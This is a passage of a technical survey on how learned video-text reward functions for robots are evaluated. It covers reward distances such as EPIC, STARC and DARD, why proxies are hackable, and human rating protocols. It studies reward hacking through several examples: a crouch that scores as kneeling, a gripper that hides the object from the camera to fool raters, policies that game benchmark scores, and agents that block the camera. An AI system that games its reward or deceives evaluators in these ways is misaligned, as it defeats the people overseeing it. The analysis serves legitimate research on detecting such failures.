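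The AIRL results show the same dependence on coverage in rewards that nobody designed to fail. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently adequate for the behaviour they were fitted on but not for what a new agent tried while learning. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy on it, gives information only about the transitions that occur during the test.

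### One frame in ten thousand

The same thing can happen in the earlier example of a CLIP reward, where half the frames show the goal (say, a kneeling humanoid) and the EPIC distance is 0.408. Goal frames score 0.30 on average and other frames 0.26, with an overall standard deviation of 0.03.

Now let a share $\varepsilon$ of the frames show a non-goal pose that scores 0.45, such as a crouch that happens to look like a perfect kneel from the camera's angle. The pose scores 0.17 above the overall mean of 0.28, and its label is 0 instead of the average 0.5. The covariance of score and label and the variance of the scores become

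$$\text{cov} = (1-\varepsilon)(0.01) - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(0.5)(0.17), \qquad \text{var} = (1-\varepsilon)(0.03)^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(0.17)^2 .$$

| Share of frames showing the pose | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.408 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.665 | 0.409 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.650 | 0.418 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.528 | 0.486 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.046 | 0.690 |

If the pose appears in one frame in 10,000, the distance changes too little to notice in practice. A set of 1,000 images has only about a 10% chance of containing the pose, and with that many images the sampling error of the distance is roughly 0.01, ten times the shift.

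The pose does, however, change the agent's best policy. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 0.022, so the pose's score of 0.45 is nearly seven standard deviations above the average for goal frames, and practically no goal state scores as high. An agent that can hold the pose receives 0.45 per step, compared with about 0.30 for kneeling. Its best policy is therefore to crouch forever, which gives a true return of zero. This is true in all of the last four rows of the table, although the distance ranges from 0.409 to 0.690.

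For rewards of this kind, the distance depends entirely on the correlation between score and label. Rocamonde and colleagues claim that the quality of the resulting policy does too, but the example shows that this is wrong if the correlation is computed on a fixed set of images. A correlation averages over frames, while the best policy depends on the highest score that the agent can reach and hold.

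A large distance does not guarantee a bad policy either. A reward that gives 1 to one in ten of the goal frames and 0 to every other frame has a correlation of only 0.23 with the label and a distance of 0.62. Yet if the agent can reach and hold one of the rewarded frames, its best policy under this reward succeeds completely. Since a reward with a distance of 0.409 can lead to total failure, the reward with the smaller distance can produce the worse policy.

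The regret bound still holds here because $K$, which the claim leaves out, accounts for the rare frame. The crouching agent spends nearly all its time in a pose that makes up one ten-thousandth of the coverage distribution, so $K$ is at least 10,000. Even in the tighter version of the bound, the distance would have to be below 0.00005 to rule out a total loss.

Adding frames from an agent trained on the reward may be a partial remedy. The pose then becomes common and the distance rises sharply, as the last row of the table shows. But like the images in the kneeling experiment, the added frames show only the poses that one training run found.

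### Regret compared with what the agent could gain

*STARC* objects to the bound on different grounds. Losing 5 units of return is a disaster if the best policy earns only 5 more than the worst, and trivial if it earns 5,000 more. The paper therefore calls a distance $d$ sound only if there is a constant $U$ such that

$$G_R(\pi_1) - G_R(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi G_R(\pi) - \min_\pi G_R(\pi)\big)\; d(R,\hat R)$$

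for every pair of rewards and every two policies of which $\hat R$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. This covers any change that looks like an improvement under $\hat R$, whereas the theorem by Gleave and colleagues covers only the two optimal policies.

EPIC is not sound in this sense in any environment. Its bound contains the size of the reward, $\lVert R\rVert_2$, which can be large even when the agent has almost no influence on its return.

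For example, a greenhouse robot might have a true reward and a substitute that both depend mostly on the weather. At each step the weather adds the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, to both rewards. The true reward also adds 0.01 if the robot waters the plants and subtracts 0.01 if it doesn't, while the substitute does the opposite. If the robot waters half the time in the coverage distribution, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. But the best policy for the substitute never waters, so it is the worst possible policy for the true reward. Shrinking the effect of watering brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero, but the robot still loses everything it could have gained, so no constant $U$ can bound this loss in terms of the distance.

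The loss is small in absolute terms, so the original bound still holds. The kind of regret that matters depends on the use, but relative regret seems more relevant for a robot with a single task. Video-text rewards could have the same problem if lighting or camera position changed the score and the reference together, though a success-or-failure label would not vary with the lighting.

The solution in *STARC* is a canonical form that also removes whatever the agent cannot influence. One version takes a fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and uses its value function $V^\pi(s)$, the return that the policy can expect from state $s$:

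$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s),$$

where $S'$ is a state that could actually follow. This is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then return to the fixed policy than to follow the fixed policy throughout. In the greenhouse, the weather cancels out. What remains is the value of watering, positive under one reward and negative under the other, so the two are as far apart as possible. The method then scales each canonical reward to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

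Every distance in the STARC family is sound and complete. Completeness means that a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has a large relative regret. EPIC is not complete either, since it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. Any other sound and complete distance differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors.

These guarantees assume finitely many states and actions, and do not solve the coverage problem. The constant $U$ is fixed for a given environment but can be enormous in a large one, where a mirage may be one state among millions. When a researcher estimates the distance from samples, a state that the samples miss has no effect on the estimate.

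In tests on small random environments with 32 states and four actions, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. These environments were small enough for the comparison to include every state, but a test on a simulated robot arm had to rely on sampling. In that test, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards as expected, with the shaped version closest and the exact opposite of the true reward furthest away (1.71), but they were too inaccurate to certify that a reward is close to the true one.

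EPIC's canonical form has the advantage of not depending on how the environment behaves, so EPIC's bound can apply to untested environments if $K$ is finite there. But *STARC* argues that one can recompute the distance for the new environment. This is reasonable for a robot that will stay in one simulator, but less so for one that will work in homes its developers have never seen.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

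The geometry behind the STARC distances also explains the earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy which can never mislead must be either equivalent to the true reward or trivial. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. The lists for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction across it in which the return rises fastest.

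If the proxy and true rewards point in exactly the same direction, they rank all policies identically. If they differ by even a small angle, some small change of policy raises the proxy's return and lowers the true return, so the proxy is hackable. The only exception is a reward that gives all policies the same return, because it has no direction.

A proxy can rank every outcome correctly and still be hackable. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a shut drawer, 0.5 for a half-shut one and 0 for an open one, while the proxy gives 1, 0.9 and 0. The proxy's pairwise accuracy is 100%. A policy that shuts the drawer 60% of the time and otherwise leaves it open earns 0.6 under both rewards. If training makes the policy always leave the drawer half shut, the proxy reward rises to 0.9 and the true reward falls to 0.5. The best policy under both rewards is still to shut the drawer every time, but an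 agent that finds this difficult may never learn to do it.

The theorem depends on including all stochastic policies, so that one policy can change gradually into another. Skalse and colleagues also showed that nontrivial unhackable proxies always exist if the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. In the drawer example, an agent that could only choose between always shutting the drawer and always leaving it half shut would not be misled. A neural network can represent a nearly continuous range of policies, so this exception offers little reassurance in practice.

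Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't distinguish a proxy that is slightly wrong from one that is very wrong. A distance also reflects how large the loss could be, which in this picture grows with the angle between the two reward directions.

### Using the real dynamics

Wulfe and colleagues proposed a distance called DARD to address EPIC's inclusion of impossible transitions. To show that these transitions matter, they constructed a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. In a simulation where an agent steers among bouncing balls, policies trained on this reward did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC.

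Learned rewards had the same problem. On a simulated robot arm, with random behaviour as the coverage distribution, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from comparisons (0.165) than for one learned by regression (0.182). But policies trained on the comparison reward had a return of only 32.8, against 82.3 for the regression reward. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the comparison reward and 0.050 for the regression reward.

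Besides a model of the environment, DARD needs a lot of computation, because its last term averages over pairs of consecutive actions. With the 64 actions used in the bouncing-balls experiment, that takes 4,096 reward evaluations per transition, or about 410 million for all 100,000 transitions. If the reward depends only on the state reached, this term cancels and 64 evaluations per transition are enough. For a CLIP reward, that would still mean rendering and scoring 6.4 million images.

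DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because it compares each transition with its close alternatives and so picks up small errors in the learned reward. In a maze like the one used for Mirage, DARD gave a regression reward a distance of 0.195 under random behaviour, while EPIC gave it 0.015. Making each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, reduced the DARD distance to 0.016. DARD is likely to have the same problem with video-text rewards, since consecutive clips are nearly identical.

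DARD also has no regret bound. *STARC* shows that DARD's last term still includes some impossible transitions, so two rewards can have a positive distance even when they agree on every possible transition. DARD can also miss disagreements about rare events. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because it was trained on data with hardly any. If the test data contain no collisions either, DARD may treat two rewards as equivalent when they disagree only about crashing.

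### Low average error, high regret

A better choice of test data might solve the problem, whichever distance is used. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) studies when a low average error guarantees low regret. The error is the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over a data distribution, which is simpler than EPIC but also an average.

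If the data include every situation with some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But how low the error must be depends on the rarest situations. If a situation makes up one millionth of the data, a reward can be completely wrong about it and add only one millionth to the average error.

For any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which some reward meets that level and still produces a policy with high regret. In some environments, no choice of data is safe. Suppose a robot has 1,000 ways of failing that have no situations in common. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one has a share of 0.1% or less. Suppose also that a reward is perfect everywhere else but scores this failure slightly higher than success. Its average error is only about 0.1% of the range of the true reward, yet the best policy under it is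 to fail in that way. Collecting different data only changes which failure is this rare.

A robot in front of a camera can probably fail in far more than 1,000 ways, counting every arm pose and every object that could block the view. But many of these failures share situations, such as the first seconds of an episode, so the argument doesn't carry over exactly.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy, which makes strange behaviour less likely. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches between error and regret can occur even with this penalty. A penalty strong enough to rule out every rare failure would probably also prevent much of the improvement that training is meant to produce.

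These worst-case results prove that a bad reward can have a low error, not that a vision-language model trained on ordinary images will be such a reward. In the maze, distance matched results for every reward that was learned rather than designed to deceive. Policies trained on the two with small distances were good, and policies trained on the two with large distances were bad. How closely a video-text reward resembles Mirage depends on whether its errors include a high score that an agent can reach and keep getting, and a distance averaged over recorded frames gives almost no information about that.

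## Human ratings of success

Human raters can judge success on tasks that no program can check, such as building a haunted house or sitting in the lotus position. Their verdicts can supply the labels for an F1 score or an EPIC distance, or the final result of a training run. How trustworthy the verdicts are depends on what question the raters answered, what they knew about each episode and what they could see in the footage.

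### The question put to the rater

The simplest question for raters is whether the agent did the task. The answer can be compared directly with a success detector's output, but it doesn't show what went wrong. *SC3-Eval* (2026), which evaluates robot policies on generated video, therefore asks three yes-or-no questions about each object: whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it.

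When the agent has to hold a pose, such as kneeling, the rater estimates what share of the episode's steps it spent in the goal state. The researcher decides what share counts as success.

A graded rubric gives credit for partial success. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses grades from 1 (the final state shows no relevant change) to 5 (it meets every requirement). A 4 means the robot missed a single minor requirement, so the rater has to decide which requirements are minor. Finer scales take more work. In *Grana* (2026), 12 people annotated 100 robot trajectories, and two reviewers checked each annotation. The reviewers accepted 76% of the annotations when the annotators scored progress directly, and 90% when the annotators instead marked subtasks and the quality of the robot's actions. Annotating a minute of video took 2.6 minutes with the first method and 1.5 minutes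 with the second.

Raters can also compare two clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which clip showed better things happening. Raters could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and typically took three to five seconds to respond. The researchers found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. A comparison can test whether a video-text reward ranks two attempts correctly, but it doesn't establish that either attempt succeeded. *R2S-Eval* (2026) had people compare 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings, and in 67 of the pairs both robots had failed. Its criteria also included smooth motion, so a rater could prefer a smooth failure to a jerky one that came closer to the goal.

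### Who rates, and what they know

A majority vote among several raters per episode can correct individual mistakes. If each of three raters is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The vote doesn't help if all three are wrong for the same reason, such as the arm hiding the object.

Three raters also take three times as many hours as one. *OSReward* had three people label each episode of a computer-using agent and write down their reasons, and more experienced reviewers settled the disagreements. The whole effort took about 800 hours. Training the raters takes time too. In *RoboJudge* (2026), annotators practised on four pools of 100 generated robot videos and received feedback after each round. Exact agreement between pairs of scores on a five-point scale rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, and agreement within one point rose from 76.2%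 to 92.1%.

Raters who know which method produced a video may unintentionally favour it. *R2S-Eval* hid the policies' identities and randomised which video came first. *SC3-Eval* removed source labels from filenames and did not tell annotators what proportion of videos came from each source.

Raters in a test of a reward model should also not see any model's verdict. For RoboRewardBench, however, Lee and colleagues showed the one person checking each example the proposed grade and a justification by GPT-5 mini. That person accepted or rejected the grade, and the researchers discarded the rejected examples. GPT-5 mini had also helped to produce many of the grades. It came second of 22 models on the finished benchmark, with an average error of 0.69 grades, ahead of the larger GPT-5 at 0.81.

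The benchmark's labels may be biased towards GPT-5 mini's judgement. On the part where human evaluators set the original scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B (0.86 against 0.85). On the rest, it did much better (0.68 against 0.89). This difference could also be due to the two parts containing different videos.

In *Event2Reward*, ten people annotated 8,146 robot trajectories without seeing the machine's annotations. The human and machine annotations agreed on the main category for 87.6% of the trajectories. This figure measures agreement between independent judgements, whereas an acceptance rate partly measures how persuasive the model's explanation was.

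### Agreement between raters

The share of episodes on which two raters agree is easy to compute but hard to interpret when most episodes have the same outcome. Suppose each rater calls 10 of 100 episodes a success, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They then agree on only five of the ten episodes that each calls a success. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

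where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportion of successes but assigned them at random. Here $p_e = 0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$, so kappa is 0.44. If each rater had called half the episodes successes, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha, $1 - D_o/D_e$, also corrects for chance agreement, by comparing the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$. It can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work, shows how large the correction can be. When five people judged whether images of equipment labels were acceptable, pairs of raters agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was 0.58. For images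 of wiring, pairs agreed only 78% of the time, but alpha was nearly the same, at 0.56.

Some papers report only how often all raters agreed. In *R2S-Eval*, the three raters were unanimous on 78.5% of video pairs in one setting and 80% in the other. Three people choosing at random between two videos would be unanimous 25% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.71 and 0.73.

Agreement also falls as videos get longer. *RoboGaze* (2026) had two annotators independently look for failures in each of 914 robot clips. Kappa was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. A video-text reward tested on long episodes is therefore compared with less reliable human ratings.

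### MineCLIP against human judges

An early agreement study in *MineDojo* (2022) tested the contrastive model MineCLIP on four Minecraft tasks that have no success detector. Human judges put together 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories for each task. The researchers used a threshold to convert MineCLIP's reward for each episode into a success or failure label, then computed F1 against the human labels. They did the same for the original CLIP, which had no Minecraft training.

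MineCLIP's attention version was then used to measure the success of agents trained on these rewards, because MineCLIP had agreed so well with people. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, followed by the success rates measured this way. "Averaging" is the MineCLIP version that ignores frame order.

| Task | F1, MineCLIP (attention) | F1, CLIP | Success, trained on MineCLIP (attention) | Success, trained on MineCLIP (averaging) | Success, trained on CLIP |
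|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 48.7 | 37.4% | 89.8% | 26.3% |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 98.4 | 33.4% | 54.3% | 9.9% |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 80.6 | 91.6% | 88.1% | 0% |
| Lay a carpet | 97.4 | 54.1 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 0% |

MineCLIP's lowest F1, 97.4, corresponds to about five errors in 200 trajectories. CLIP's results on portals and carpets are worse than they look, because calling everything a success gives an F1 of 66.7 when the set has equal numbers of successes and failures. F1 changes with the success rate, so these figures hold only for an even split. Judges who assemble a set of successes and failures will probably choose clear cases, which makes agreement easier.

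The success rates in the fourth column are circular because the attention version of MineCLIP provided the agents' only reward on these tasks and was also used to judge whether they had succeeded. If it misclassifies some arrangement of blocks as a carpet, training pushes the agent towards that arrangement and the evaluation counts the result as a success. The 97.6% success rate for laying a carpet shows that the agents learned to do what MineCLIP classifies as laying a carpet. The F1 study makes it plausible that they also laid carpets, but only if the 100 failures included the kinds of mistake that training on MineCLIP encourages.

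Training and judging agents with the same model doesn't guarantee high scores. Agents trained on the attention version of MineCLIP found a portal in only 37.4% of episodes when that version judged them, far less often than agents trained on the averaging version. Using the attention version to judge agents trained on the averaging version is a little more independent, but the two versions learned from the same videos and are likely to share many errors. The comparison with CLIP-trained agents is less fair, since MineCLIP judged them although they had never been trained to score well on it.

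On the task of finding an ocean, CLIP agreed with the human labels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 98.4, but agents trained on its reward found an ocean in under 10% of episodes, according to MineCLIP. Recognising an ocean in a finished episode is evidently much easier than guiding an agent to one.

People could have broken the circle by rating a sample of the trained agents' episodes. *MineDojo* describes human scoring as precise but more expensive.

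Researchers still validate a judge on one set of videos and use it on another. *OSCAR* (2026) tested a generative judge on 50 successful and 50 failed real-robot clips with human labels. The judge matched 78 of the 100 labels, accepting five failures and rejecting 17 successes, for an F1 of 75 on the scale above. But *OSCAR* used the judge to score videos generated by a model of the robot's world, and these may contain errors that never appear in real footage.

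### One rater and a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues had a person rate their trained agents. They trained the simulated humanoid on eight tasks, each with a CLIP reward for a single sentence. For each task, they trained four times with different random seeds and took the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across the runs. One of the researchers then watched 100 episodes from that checkpoint and put each into one of five groups, according to whether the humanoid was in the goal state for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the episode's 100 steps.

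By the same half-the-time standard as in the kneeling experiment, the success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for standing on one leg and for crossing the arms. (A figure caption in the paper sets the bar at more than half the steps. With only five groups, episodes in the middle one would pass under one wording and fail under the other.)

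The written criteria rule out some near misses. A kneeling humanoid must have both knees on the floor and must not be "kneeling in the air". Hands that touch without the arms crossing don't count as crossed arms.

Choosing the checkpoint by CLIP reward was a sensible way to test the reward, because human ratings did not influence the choice and exploitable errors should appear in the highest-scoring behaviour. For crossed arms, the highest-scoring checkpoint from four runs failed in all 100 episodes, which would not have been apparent from the CLIP reward alone. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make it impossible to balance on one leg.

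The same choice makes the success rates a poor estimate of a typical run's performance, since each rate comes from the run that CLIP scored highest out of four. 100 episodes from one policy are also much weaker evidence than 100 separately trained policies. If the policy has learned one way to kneel, the rater watches nearly the same movement 100 times.

Only one person rated the videos, so agreement between raters can't be computed, and that person knew what the project hoped to find. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol very basic and possibly biased, and published videos so that readers could judge the results. A second rater would probably have changed little for a humanoid that kneels throughout. The 64% success rate for hands on hips is more doubtful, because it depends on where the rater draws the line between hips and chest.

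### Two blinded raters

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used a more careful study design. A language model wrote reward programs for simulated robots, and in some of the methods a generative vision-language model rated videos of the trained policies to choose among the programs. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies on five-point scales, once for completing the task and once for doing it naturally. They saw the clips in random order without any sign of which method had produced them, and some clips were shown again without notice to test whether a rater would give the same rating. Each clip also had a benchmark score measured on the same episode.

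When rating task completion, a rater who saw a clip again gave the same rating 84% of the time, with an alpha of 0.95. The two raters matched each other exactly 42% of the time, with an alpha of 0.74 and a rank correlation of 0.83. Alpha treats one rater being consistently stricter as disagreement, while rank correlation does not. For naturalness, alpha between the raters was only 0.57. The samples were small, with just 24 clips judged for completion by both raters. Both raters were authors who knew the study's purpose, so they were only partly blinded.

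The comparison with the benchmark scores shows where human ratings work. Both columns of averages run from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robot caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
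| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations have opposite causes. In Assistax, the raters were too generous. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching the right spot. In HumanoidBench, the score was too high because it rewarded staying upright and moving forward, while the raters didn't count the resulting flailing as walking. Two scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned comparable scores. Someone has to watch the clips to tell whether a low correlation comes from errors in the ratings or in the score.

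The vision-language judge, Claude Opus 5, was given 20 frames per episode. On low-scoring policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings. On high-scoring policies, its average deviation was about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for people. Some of the judge's deviation could come from correctly rejecting policies that had gamed the score, but people rejected such policies too and their ratings were still closer to the benchmark score.

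### What the camera hides

Most raters see the same footage as the reward model. *R2S-Eval* gave its annotators exactly the videos that the model received, which makes the comparison fair but means that both miss whatever the videos don't show.

The best-known case of human evaluators mistaking failure for success is a gripper that appeared to grasp an object but was only between the object and the camera. OpenAI described it in a June 13, 2017 post about work by Christiano and colleagues, but it isn't in their paper. In their method, people compare clips, a network learns a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward while people keep comparing new clips. The evaluators presumably preferred the clips that looked like grasps, so the network learned to reward that position.

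A video-text reward model would mistake a pose that only looks successful from the camera's angle for true success. Raters watching from the same angle would then confirm the error, and they could agree perfectly. OpenAI addressed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

Adding cameras is a more general response. Liang and colleagues collected robot videos from up to three cameras and labelled whether each view was enough to judge the task. None of the 27 evaluators they tested indicated when the decisive view was missing. A person given all the views can catch the resulting errors. But if the reward model receives the same views, training may find a pose that looks right from all of them, so raters need evidence that the reward model doesn't use in order to check it.

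In a simulator, that evidence can come from the internal state. Checking whether a humanoid's knees touch the floor would settle whether it is kneeling in the air, even without a full detector for kneeling. The internal state would also reveal things that no camera angle shows. One Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the task's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Christiano and colleagues instead removed the penalty for large motor forces from their simulated tasks because raters couldn't see those forces. That made the comparison with human preferences fairer, but it meant the standard no longer accounted for violent movements. On a real robot, force sensors or a person standing beside it can provide some of the evidence that a simulator would.

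Raters with better evidence will disagree with the reward more often, partly because the model's footage doesn't show everything needed to judge success. Rating each episode twice, first from that footage alone and then with additional evidence, would separate these errors from those the model could have avoided. Suppose a reward accepts 100 episodes. Raters accept 92 of them after seeing only the model's footage, and 70 after also seeing a side view and the contact readings. A better model could have caught the first eight errors from the same footage, but catching the other 22 requires another camera or sensor.

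Episodes that nobody can judge need the same care. Christiano and colleagues left out the pairs that raters marked "can't tell", and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* left out 13 ratings of clips that a rater had flagged as unjudgeable. Leaving these out is reasonable when the bad views are accidental. But an agent that has learned to block the camera also produces such episodes, and excluding them would remove the evidence of the blocking.

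## Held-out tasks, scenes and robots

Most of the tests described so far check a reward on tasks that somebody has already recorded. But the main appeal of a video-text reward is that a person can describe a new task in a sentence and immediately start training a robot on it. To test this, researchers keep certain tasks, scenes or robots out of the reward model's training data and measure how well it scores them.

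### What a split can show

The table lists what can differ between training and test, taking a model trained on videos of a drawer closing as the example.

| New in the test | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Shut the drawer" | The score doesn't depend on one phrasing |
| Object | A drawer of another colour or shape | The score isn't tied to one object's appearance |
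| Task | Opening a door | The reward works for tasks that nobody has recorded |
| Scene | Another room, with other things on the table | The reward works outside the lab that supplied the data |
| Camera | A view from the side | The camera can move without retraining the model |
| Robot | An arm with a different gripper | Labs with other hardware can use the reward |
| Policy | Attempts by an agent that moves differently | The reward can judge unfamiliar behaviour |

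Reinforcement learning always requires the last of these, because the agent's policy keeps changing as it trains.

Papers use "held out" for all seven, though they differ greatly. The 268 SO-101 episodes on which Chen tested RoboJev come from recording sessions outside the training data, but the robot, its surroundings and six of the eight tasks are familiar. Balanced accuracy was 95.2% on the whole set and 92.5% on the 80 episodes of the two new tasks. It was 78.2% in unfamiliar labs, often with unfamiliar robots. New tasks in familiar surroundings reduced RoboJev's accuracy much less than new surroundings did, although two tasks are a small sample.

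Chen also removed every training video from the 106 people whose videos appear in the community test. Otherwise the same kitchen or desk could have been in both sets.

Outsiders don't know what general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra were trained on, so any public robot video may have been in the training data. Newly recorded videos are the safest test.

### Near-duplicate tasks

A task with a new name can still be nearly the same as a training task. Meta-World has four button-pressing tasks, which differ in whether the button faces up or forward and whether a wall is in the way. When Roy and colleagues tested their rewards on the plain version, they removed all four from the training data to prevent leakage. A model trained on the other three would have seen nearly the same movement paired with nearly the same sentence.

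Roy and colleagues trained on 132 demonstrations, three per task, which covers 44 of Meta-World's 50 tasks. The missing six are the four button tasks, drawer opening and door opening. The training data still included related tasks: pushing the button on a coffee machine, closing the drawer and closing the door. It's hard to say how much these helped. The closing tasks may even have hurt, since a model that learned to give high scores to images of a shut drawer, largely regardless of the verb, would give lower scores as the drawer opened.

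Comparing task names also misses tasks that share a text description. Meta-World has separate tasks for pressing a handle from the front and from the side, but Roy and colleagues describe both as "press the handle down".

One solution is to report results separately for held-out tasks that closely resemble training tasks. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) does this for Meta-World, though it studies robot policies and models of their environment, not rewards. It counts pressing a button from the front as a "near variant" because the training tasks include pressing one from above, and it counts hammering and basketball as new tasks.

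### Video-Language Critic on unseen tasks

Alakuijala and colleagues put Meta-World's 50 tasks in alphabetical order and held out every fifth one. They trained Video-Language Critic on the other 40, using about 1,600 successful and 1,300 failed episodes. They made the failures by replacing a demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time.

Alakuijala and colleagues then trained agents on the held-out tasks. Four of the ten were too hard to solve reliably even with the hand-written reward, which left two easy tasks and four hard ones. The table gives success rates in per cent at the point in training where an agent with the hand-written reward solves the task. Every agent also received a sparse reward for true success, and the last row gives results for agents trained with that reward alone. The researchers fine-tuned the five earlier rewards on the same 40 tasks.

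| Learned reward | Two easy tasks | Four hard tasks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | 58 ± 22 | 79 ± 8 | 72 ± 11 |
| LIV | 30 ± 10 | 63 ± 5 | 39 ± 11 |
| LOReL | 57 ± 21 | 60 ± 6 | 59 ± 9 |
| RoboCLIP | 46 ± 26 | 51 ± 11 | 50 ± 12 |
| Voltron | 18 ± 10 | 35 ± 11 | 29 ± 9 |
| R3M | 2 ± 1 | 24 ± 14 | 16 ± 10 |
| None (sparse reward only) | 39 ± 12 | 42 ± 10 | 41 ± 8 |

If the ± figures are standard errors, as in the paper's learning curves, Video-Language Critic's 37-point lead over the sparse reward on the hard tasks is nearly three times its standard error. That is good evidence that Video-Language Critic helped on tasks it wasn't trained on. Its lead over LIV or LOReL on those tasks is a little under twice the standard error, and on the easy tasks it had no clear lead over LOReL or the sparse reward. LIV's figures are inconsistent, since its rates on the easy and hard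 tasks imply about 52% overall, not 39%. Agents seem to have done worse with R3M added than with the sparse reward alone.

The alphabetical split is an easier test than it looks. Variants of a task are adjacent in the list, so holding out every fifth task splits them between the training and test sets. For instance, at most one of the four button tasks can be held out. One held-out task was turning a faucet on, and the model had trained on turning it off. The result therefore supports a claim about new tasks that closely resemble training tasks, in the same simulator and with the same robot.

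A second test trained no agents and measured how often each reward picked out the one successful execution among six. On the held-out tasks, Video-Language Critic did so 80% of the time, compared with 46% for RoboCLIP, 36% for LOReL and 17% for a random guess. Video-Language Critic's accuracy ranged from 20% on one task to 100% on several. The wrong executions aimed at random positions, so presumably few of them came close to succeeding.

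Alakuijala and colleagues tested the effect of appearance separately by darkening the scene and adding noise to the images. Results were somewhat worse on two of the six tasks but not on the other four.

### From real robots to a simulator

In a harder test, Alakuijala and colleagues trained another version of the model on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many robotics labs, using the 698,000 episodes that have written instructions. They then used this version as a reward in Meta-World, where the objects, lighting, camera and style of instruction all differ from those in the training data. Meta-World's arm, a Sawyer, appears in only 0.33% of the training videos.

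| Reward | 12 easy tasks | 13 hard tasks | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 53 ± 6 | 62 ± 5 | 58 ± 4 |
| With the Open X-Embodiment model | 54 ± 6 | 72 ± 5 | 63 ± 4 |
| With a model trained on all 50 Meta-World tasks | 65 ± 5 | 91 ± 3 | 78 ± 3 |

The gain of 5 points over the sparse reward is smaller than its standard error, which is nearly 6 if the two figures are independent. The gain on the hard tasks, 10 points, is more promising but still uncertain. Training on Meta-World itself gained 20 points overall, so most of the possible benefit was lost in transfer.

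Alakuijala and colleagues also report that agents with the transferred reward learned 2.1 times as fast on average. That average covers only tasks that agents solved both with and without the learned reward, so it excludes any task that an agent never solved because the reward misled it. The researchers acknowledge that the model misrepresented a few tasks.

### How RoboRewardBench makes failures

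Large collections of robot videos contain few failures, because people mostly record successful demonstrations. A reward model trained on these videos could learn to label every attempt a success. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, gave them all the top grade of 5, and made lower-graded examples from the same videos in two ways.

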